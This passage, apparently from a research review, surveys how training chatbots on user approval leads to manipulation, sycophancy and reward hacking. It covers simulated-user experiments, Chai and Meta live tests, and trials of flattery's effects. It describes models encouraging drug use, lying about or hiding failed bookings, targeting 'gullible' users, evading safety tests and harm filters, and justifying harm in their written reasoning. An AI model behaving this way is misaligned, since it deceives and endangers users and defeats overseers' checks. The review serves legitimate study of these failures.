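Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated that kind of repeated retraining in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and put it through many rounds of conversation with simulated users.

In each round, the chatbot replied to a new set of users, whose opening situations were generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single rated replies instead of pairs, then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second.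 The updated chatbot began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use, theft or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
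| Risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Strong agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model mostly behaved acceptably, though it gave some bad advice about risky acts and often agreed with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme with further training. When a chef who had previously overdosed asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model called a small hit "a great idea". It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

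Williams and colleagues also saw the same kinds of behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that trains only on the best conversations led to similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

The original model almost never encouraged drug use, but repeated rounds of approval tuning can still lead it to do so. Each round starts from the replies that the previous one made more common, so a slightly more indulgent tone in the first round can become open encouragement several rounds later.

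### Singling out gameable users

In the main experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking errors, which users cannot see, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into gameable ones, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who did not. The chatbot could read a short memory note about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent.

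Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers gave the trained model two cases that differed only in the character traits in the memory note. In both, a user named Mateo had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot told the "independent" Mateo that it was time to explore the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

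So few users could have such an effect because the method trains only on conversations with extreme ratings. If gameable users' conversations received the highest ratings, that 2% of users could supply almost a third of the top sixteenth. Given some clue to tell the two groups apart, the chatbot can then learn to treat them differently, because giving each group what it likes earns the highest total rating.

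The clue that marks users as gameable can be arbitrary. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues removed the words about gullibility and made favourite colour the only clue. The chatbot learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had with the original notes, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

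When gameable users, who would reward harmful behavior, had the same notes and opening messages as other users, the chatbot could tell the two groups apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded it.

A memory note can also make a chatbot more agreeable without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. To detect targeting that comes from training, a tester must therefore compare the model before and after training with the same notes.

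Using paid annotators offers some protection against this. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In a consumer product, the chatbot's memory describes the same user who rates the reply, so it can learn to tailor its tricks to that user.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two sycophancy tests from the 2023 Anthropic work and a widely used toxicity test. The answers test measures how much a user's stated opinion affects the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The feedback test measures how much the model's praise for a piece of work depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test counts the prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

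| Training | Answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The booking model, which lied about reservations, was indistinguishable from the original, and the model that gave dangerous advice looked less sycophantic than before. Only the politics model and the therapy model whose users were all gameable showed a clear rise in sycophancy, though not on the feedback test.

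Trivia questions are unlikely to reveal the learned behaviour, because they involve no failed booking for the chatbot to hide and no sign that the user is gullible. A better test would use the kinds of conversation the chatbot was trained on and vary the information it receives about the user. This would be difficult for an outside auditor, because normally only the developer has the training conversations.

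The harmful habits sometimes carried over to new situations. For example, the model trained on risky acts also lied consistently about bookings. The low scores were therefore due partly to the choice of test questions and partly to the behaviour's limited spread.

### Two attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing HH-RLHF and a second public safety dataset into every round of training, in amounts up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce it in therapy talk, but it improved the test results, cutting the answers score from 0.14 for the original model to 0.06. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that training had made the model safer.

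The other fix used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot learned to produce them after training only on borderline cases that the judge had classified as acceptable. If the more indulgent of two acceptable replies tends to get the higher rating, training can keep making the chatbot more indulgent until its replies are well beyond what the judge would accept. The judge would have been more useful for checking finished replies, since the conversations it let through in these two settings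 were much less harmful than average.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to hide the failures by discouraging people from booking. When a user asked about a film festival after the booking tool had failed, the chatbot warned that watching subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. The judge often missed this tactic, even though it had access to the error and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. Users would probably also find it harder to detect than a false confirmation, because they would eventually discover a missing reservation but might never learn of the error if they were talked out of booking.

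Another possible safeguard, monitoring a chatbot's written reasoning for bad intentions, would have missed most of the harmful advice in one experiment. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to write out its motives before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, for instance by reasoning that a man three days off methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job. The model's training had not used such written reasoning. The researchers pressed the model unusually hard to explain itself, however, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

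### Are the simulated users realistic?

Some features of the simulation were deliberately artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience and rated later replies more generously. In the therapy conversations, a language model was told to act like someone who rewards bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such feedback exists, but not how common it is.

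Real users may reward a harmful reply because they enjoy agreement, rate it too early, want to encourage the chatbot or cannot see what it did. Williams and colleagues argue that such users need not be common, because their chatbot learned to exploit even a 2% minority.

Human evidence supports part of this. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers rated a misleading assistant well until they learned whether the product suited them. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those tasks had lower stakes than drug use or violence.

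The 2% result is hard to apply to a live product because every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas only about 0.1% of messages to Meta's assistant receive a heart. Gameable users might click so rarely that their preferences never reach the training data. Or they might click more than other people, especially if they depend on the chatbot, in which case 2% of users could supply far more than 2% of the feedback. The simulation doesn't show which is more likely.

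It also left out what happens over time. Most of the training used conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not rise much further. Simulated users also could not stop using the app after a bad outcome, as real users might.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Provocation depends on an audience, which a simulated therapy session doesn't have. El and Zou (2025) came closer to providing one in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to win over groups of simulated people. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

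El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in two ways. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. One method trained the model only on the version most of them preferred. The other also trained it to predict their comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked each message for problems.

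| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
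| Disinformation in campaigns | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social posts encouraging harm | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social posts encouraging harm | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The most quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49 for Qwen with the second form of training. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular with the simulated readers but cut its disinformation from about 80 posts to 57, so greater popularity did not always require more false claims. The readers saw only the posts, not the news articles, so they had no reliable way to penalise an invented detail.

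Populist rhetoric is the measure closest to provocation. It rose by 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points in Qwen and 1.4 to 2.0 in Llama. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and both trained versions added that the "radical progressive left" was attacking it. This result also replicated best when El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic demographic profiles. Populism again rose in both models, by an average of 19.3% from its starting level. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

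These findings are evidence of a modest drift toward divisive language when an audience chooses between political messages. They are weaker evidence about insults or hostile replies, because the models wrote campaign statements and did not argue with anyone. The audience also picked a favourite, so an angry reaction could not help a post as it might on a social network that rewards every reply.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the audience's choices, because El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals but not with models trained on randomly chosen versions of the same messages. In the sales task, Qwen trained on the preferred versions beat the original in only 50.08% of contests, yet its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Something other than success with buyers may have caused part of that rise, and with so few misleading pitches, chance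 may explain some of it.

El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This shows that the model had learned to write pitches that appeal to people, but not that people rewarded deception. Misleading claims had increased by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if all the additional misleading pitches had turned certain losses into wins, they would explain about a third of a point of the 6.2-point gain over an even split, so most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing.

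### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), gives reason to doubt that developers can easily build a warm chatbot that still corrects its users. The researchers found that making models warmer can also make them less accurate and more inclined to flatter. If approval tuning makes a companion app more affectionate, it may therefore increase flattery even when users never reward agreement directly. But the researchers trained for warmth itself, so their result can't show whether approval tuning produces warmth.

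A related experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that the definition of warmth matters. Many developers now have a language model, rather than people, score replies against written criteria. The researchers chose 20 appealing values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two sets of criteria for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each set for 1,000 steps.

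For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on its opposite. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on neutral criteria. The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and almost 3 by the end. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

The researchers had deliberately picked values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. When they instead picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The wording of the criteria also explains much of the effect. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A model trained on such criteria learns to agree because they treat agreement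 as kindness. Criteria that rewarded both a gentle tone and a clear correction might produce a different result, but none in the experiment were written to do that.

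## Live product tests that tuned chatbots on user signals

Researchers decide what simulated users like, but Chai and Meta have published tests that used approval signals from real users. Each company then randomly assigned other real users to a tuned or an untuned version of its chatbot. Chai rewarded replies that kept a conversation going, and Meta rewarded replies likely to get a heart reaction.

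### Chai's reward for a longer conversation

In 2023 Chai's app ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues left the chatbot itself alone and trained a much smaller model, usually a version of GPT-2, to score its replies. The training data came from the app's logs, and each example paired a reply with what the user did next. The developers tried three ways of labelling a reply:

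- **Continuation:** the last K replies of a conversation are bad, and all earlier ones are good. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values did not help further.
- **Retry:** a reply is bad if the user asked for a different one, and good otherwise.
- **Stars:** a reply is good if the user gave it at least a chosen number of stars.

The live app then used best-of-4 to pick each reply.

In a first round of tests, Chai compared conversation length over about twelve hours, with and without the reward model. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a retention test, in which Chai split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and counted how many were still using the app after thirty days.

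The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the largest gain in its results is 54%. That version also used a different underlying chatbot, which alone lengthened conversations by 16%. With the chatbot held fixed, the best reward model in the results added about 51%. The published text still has unfilled placeholders such as "X%", so the 70% may come from a test that the developers never wrote up.

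Training on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with about 5 for a reward model with ten times as many parameters. Chai also had plenty of data. On its blog, it reported serving over 70 million replies a day, of which users retried about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%.

All the length figures leave out conversations of more than 100 messages. A few ran past 5,000 and would have made the average unstable. But the cutoff also removes the people most absorbed in the app, who would matter most in a study of dependence.

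### Longer conversations and returning users

The thirty-day test compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, and Chai did not publish the starting rate. If 100 of every 1,000 new users normally remained after a month, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 130. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, while the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance.

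A developer who judged the three chatbots by conversation length would have released the one that did least for retention. The continuation label may be part of the reason, because a message sent out of annoyance or guilt gets the same label as one sent with pleasure. A retry is closer to a complaint about the reply itself.

Star ratings were a weak guide to conversation length. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted four-star ratings lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies seems to have lengthened conversations more than seeking top-rated ones did.

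### What happened to the replies

Irvine and colleagues did not report how the chatbot's replies changed. They did not count compliments, claims of affection or insults, or test whether the bot began trying to keep users from leaving. Their results show that the tuning raised the signals Chai cared about, but not whether the bot's replies drifted in any particular direction.

Choosing among four drafts also limits how far a chatbot can change. A trait that appears in 5% of drafts can appear in at most 19% of the replies users see, even if the reward model always scores drafts with that trait highest. The developers said they were releasing the conversations and labels, so an outsider could check which traits appear before users leave.

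Some changes would not count as drift, because Chai wanted them. In Motherboard's 2023 report on the suicide of a Chai user, as copied in the AI Incident Database, a Chai co-founder said that the "optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work.

A later Chai experiment, reported in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), did score the replies. Users of the app can rewrite what the bot says, and the developers fine-tuned one version of a chatbot on all of these edits and another only on edits that passed a moderation filter. A separate classifier then estimated how likely each version's replies were to be safe.

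| Version | Safety score | Users active on day 30, against an older baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Filtered edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All edits, with moderation in the live app | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Training on everything users wrote lowered the bot's safety score to 45.7%, and more users stayed. But retention was highest when a moderation layer then blocked unsafe text, so the unsafe language was probably not what kept people. They may have stayed because users' edits taught the bot to write better fiction. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The safety score also does not distinguish an insult to the user from violence in a story the user asked for, so the drop is only weak evidence of provocation.

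### Chai since 2023

Chai's later publications report much more about engagement than about what its bots say. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which three small chatbots took turns at random within one conversation, each using the 2023 reward model to choose its replies. The developers compared this mixture with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for thirty days and found that the mixture did better on time spent and retention, but they did not compare the content of the replies.

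A timeline on Chai's website shows that the company soon moved from choosing among drafts to changing the chatbot itself. In May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". By December 2023 it was choosing from eight drafts instead of four, and in 2024 and 2025 it added newer training methods that it credits with engagement gains of 20% and 15%. In November 2025 it said the goal of its research on larger models was to increase revenue and screen time. The company's news page describes a further tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the base model.

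These methods can apply far more optimisation pressure than best-of-four, so the 2023 experiments are weak evidence of how Chai's current bots behave. Chai's research page, *Applied Research*, lists only two papers, from March 2023 and January 2024.

### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta's experiment provides much more information about the replies. Han and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained a smaller model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%.

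They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the heart reward. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
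| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

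Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the untuned version's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the lighter weight.

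The safety result is less clear. Violations rose by 1.4 points at the lighter weight but no further when the researchers tripled the weight, and they report no margin of error. Users seldom give a heart to even a correct refusal, so the heart model scored some of these refusals too low, which is a plausible cause of the rise. Filtering the model's training data barely helped, and the developers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

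### More cheerful, and quicker to say goodbye

The clearest change was in tone. A sentiment classifier scored the tuned versions as more positive, and researchers reading the replies noticed more exclamation marks. Average reply length hardly changed, so longer answers did not cause the extra hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

Han and colleagues also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. One reply it scored highly included the line, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." This comes close to seeking intimacy, but the researchers did not measure how often the tuned chatbots claimed affection or agreed with a user's mistakes. The experiment is evidence of a warmer tone but not yet of flattery, since a cheerful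 reply can still correct someone.

The tuned chatbots also began ending conversations too early. In the training data, messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. The heart may have been thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to score the farewell itself highly. Training then made farewells more common even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, the version with the highest heart weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

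In Han and colleagues' figures, most of the rise in "bye" had already happened at a weight of 0.1, although they saw this kind of visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. In one example, the version tuned at that lower weight answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untuned one.

This is strong evidence of drift, because the use of "bye" rose with the weight on the heart reward and the developers did not want this increase.

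### Hearts and continuation pull in opposite directions

When a user says good night, a plain "Sleep well!" fails under Chai's continuation rule but is one of the replies most likely to succeed under Meta's heart rule. Tuning on hearts therefore encourages a bot to say goodbye before the user is ready to leave, while tuning on continuation discourages goodbyes altogether.

The two signals also separate affection from clinging, two parts of intimacy-seeking that seem to belong together. Hearts favoured affectionate language but also the opposite of clinging. Continuation can favour clinging whether or not the words are affectionate. A single score for "relationship-seeking" could miss this difference, since a rise in warmth might hide a fall in pressure to stay.

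The two companies' tests cannot be fully compared because Chai did not report how its bots answered goodbyes, and Han and colleagues did not report whether conversations became shorter. Researchers have found companion apps that pressure users who try to leave, but this does not show that training on whether users keep chatting caused the pressure.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, changing the signal while keeping the chatbot and the conversations the same. They used logs from BlenderBot, a public chatbot that Meta had released for research. They trained a separate reward model on each signal, had BlenderBot draft 20 replies, and kept the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly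 content.

| What the reward model predicted | Controversial | Unfriendly | Crowdworkers' preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original bot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| The user will reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 point |
| The user will write at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 points |
| The user will write a joyful message of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

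The last column is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost. Tuning the bot to get any reply from users made it more controversial and no more popular, while tuning it to get joyful replies halved the controversy. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first bot may have provoked users into answering once more.

The results are in half-point steps, which suggests that each percentage is based on about 200 replies. If so, the rise from 17.0% to 24.5% could be chance, but the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is much too large to be chance. The researchers chose replies for conversations that had already taken place, so the results don't show whether the provocative ones would have kept real users talking.

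The result qualifies the prediction that private chats discourage hostility towards the user. The prediction holds only if the signal distinguishes users' happy replies from angry ones. If any reply counts as a success, a user who writes back to complain about an insult reinforces the behaviour.

### Why Meta kept two signals out of direct training

Meta later described a separate product in which users create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from trained annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. Each of the eight post-launch versions went through a seven-day A/B test, and seven raised engagement.

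The developers also trained models to predict thumbs-up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They decided not to use either as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

- Users often leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The developers compare the result to the flattery problem that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
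- Users skip the thumbs-up when a bot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, have very different rates of positive feedback. A model can guess the score from the topic without judging the reply.
- A user who is already in a good mood may reward a poor reply, because earlier turns affect the feedback.

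The first two fit the heart experiment well, since both tuned versions there said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions.

One release, version 12, was optimised too hard. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, the number of active users hardly changed, and their engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. The developers changed their data and annotation guidelines, and decided to keep this rate below 65% in future releases.

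That correction worked partly because users responded badly. Emoji use had already spiked in version 11, which raised engagement among active users by 18.2%. An A/B test on engagement can reveal drift that drives people away, but drift that users enjoy shows up as an improvement.

Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. This resembles the more cheerful tone in the heart experiment, but it is weaker evidence that approval caused the change, because the developers also changed the training data, fixed particular faults and added image generation.

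The source of such a habit can be hard to trace, as a smaller experiment shows. The developers removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Alternatively, the reward model may have scored cheerful wording higher, and cheerful replies tend to contain more emojis.

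### What the company tests leave out

Company employees ran all the live tests and chose which to publish. They had reason to present the methods as successful, although Meta's researchers also reported the repeated goodbyes and the failed version 12. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures. Meta redacted the numbers on a chart comparing the heart model's predictions with real heart rates, and Nie and colleagues define their measure of engagement depth only as an aggregate, without saying whether it counts minutes or messages.

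The tests were also short. Chai's length tests ran for about twelve hours, Meta's character tests for seven days, and the longest retention tests for thirty. Han and colleagues did not report whether the heart-tuned versions brought more people back, which matters because a bot that says goodbye too soon could collect more hearts but lose users. They named retention and trust as signals to explore later.

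None of the live tests measured harm to users. Safety scores rate the bot's words, and retention does not distinguish people who depend on a bot from people who simply enjoy it. Neither company reported data on users' loneliness, sleep, spending or relationships with other people. Chai also lacked a basic protection. Australia's eSafety Commissioner found that it did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages.

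## Randomised trials of what users approve of and what it does to them

Company tests show what gets hearts or longer conversations, but little about how the winning chatbot affects its users. Academic researchers have studied these effects by randomly assigning people to chatbot versions with fixed behaviour and measuring both what people like and how the chatbot affects them. These trials can show whether users approve of a trait, which must be true before approval tuning can spread it, and whether the trait benefits them. They can't show drift, because nobody trains the chatbot on the ratings.

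### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered in popular Reddit comments or professional advice columns. GPT-4o then labelled whether each human or chatbot reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

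The paper reports that chatbots affirmed users "49% more often than humans", a gap measured in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* wrongly reports this as a chatbot being 49% more likely than a person to agree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had published the underlying counts in a preprint with the same title as the paper. On advice questions, among replies that clearly took a side, humans affirmed the user 39.1% of the time, and the chatbots between 77.2% (Mistral-7B) and 94.3% (DeepSeek). The chatbots averaged 87.4%, 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder also charts the gaps in points, from 38 to 55. The Science paper gives 48% for these questions, so the 49% probably includes a second set of prompts.

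The gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13 when replies that took no clear side are counted too. These made up 69% of human replies and 57% to 86% of chatbot replies, depending on the chatbot. With them included, humans explicitly affirmed the user in 12% of replies and chatbots in 25% on average. Open disapproval differed more, appearing in 19% of human replies and about 3% of chatbot replies.

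Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts whose writers the readers had blamed, so the human rate of support was set at zero. The chatbots cleared the writer in 51% of cases. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. When the chatbots took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

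The chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The chatbot called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Such wording can sound neutral while excusing the user.

Strangers on Reddit may be a harsh standard, since a friend would probably be kinder. Shaoshuai Meng raised a similar objection in a letter to *Science*. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider.

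### What agreement did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The preprint covers only two of them, with 1,604 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a woman staying with her sister calls the sister delusional for expecting her 16-year-old niece to cook dinner. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to say the woman was in the wrong. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

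The table shows how the people who got the supportive chatbot differed from those who got the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
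| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

People still preferred the supportive chatbot, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the style experiment, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The supportive chatbot influenced people's views of their own quarrels less than their views of imagined ones, but they liked it just as much. They rated its quality 0.46 points higher in the live chat and 0.42 points higher in the style experiment.

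The supportive chatbot's advantage of 0.46 points is modest. Judging from the published margin of error, a randomly chosen user of the supportive chatbot would give it a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical one would give theirs about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. That is close to the 55% preference for inappropriate agreement in Chatbot Arena, and training can magnify a preference of that size.

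The style of the reply mattered much less than its verdict. A warm, informal tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not reliably raise their ratings of quality or their wish to return. People rated a reply higher when they were told a person wrote it, but it was no more persuasive than the same reply labelled as AI. Labelling replies as AI therefore seems unlikely to protect users from flattery.

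One possible reason for the effect is that the supportive chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats, much less often than the critical chatbot did.

Because every participant got either support or criticism, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ordinary chatbots are closer to the supportive version, though. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed the user's actions about as often as the supportive chatbot did.

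### Agreement about politics and relationships

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included the comparison group that the quarrel experiments lacked. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments:

- In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version told to validate their views, and one with a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.
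- The second repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.
- The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

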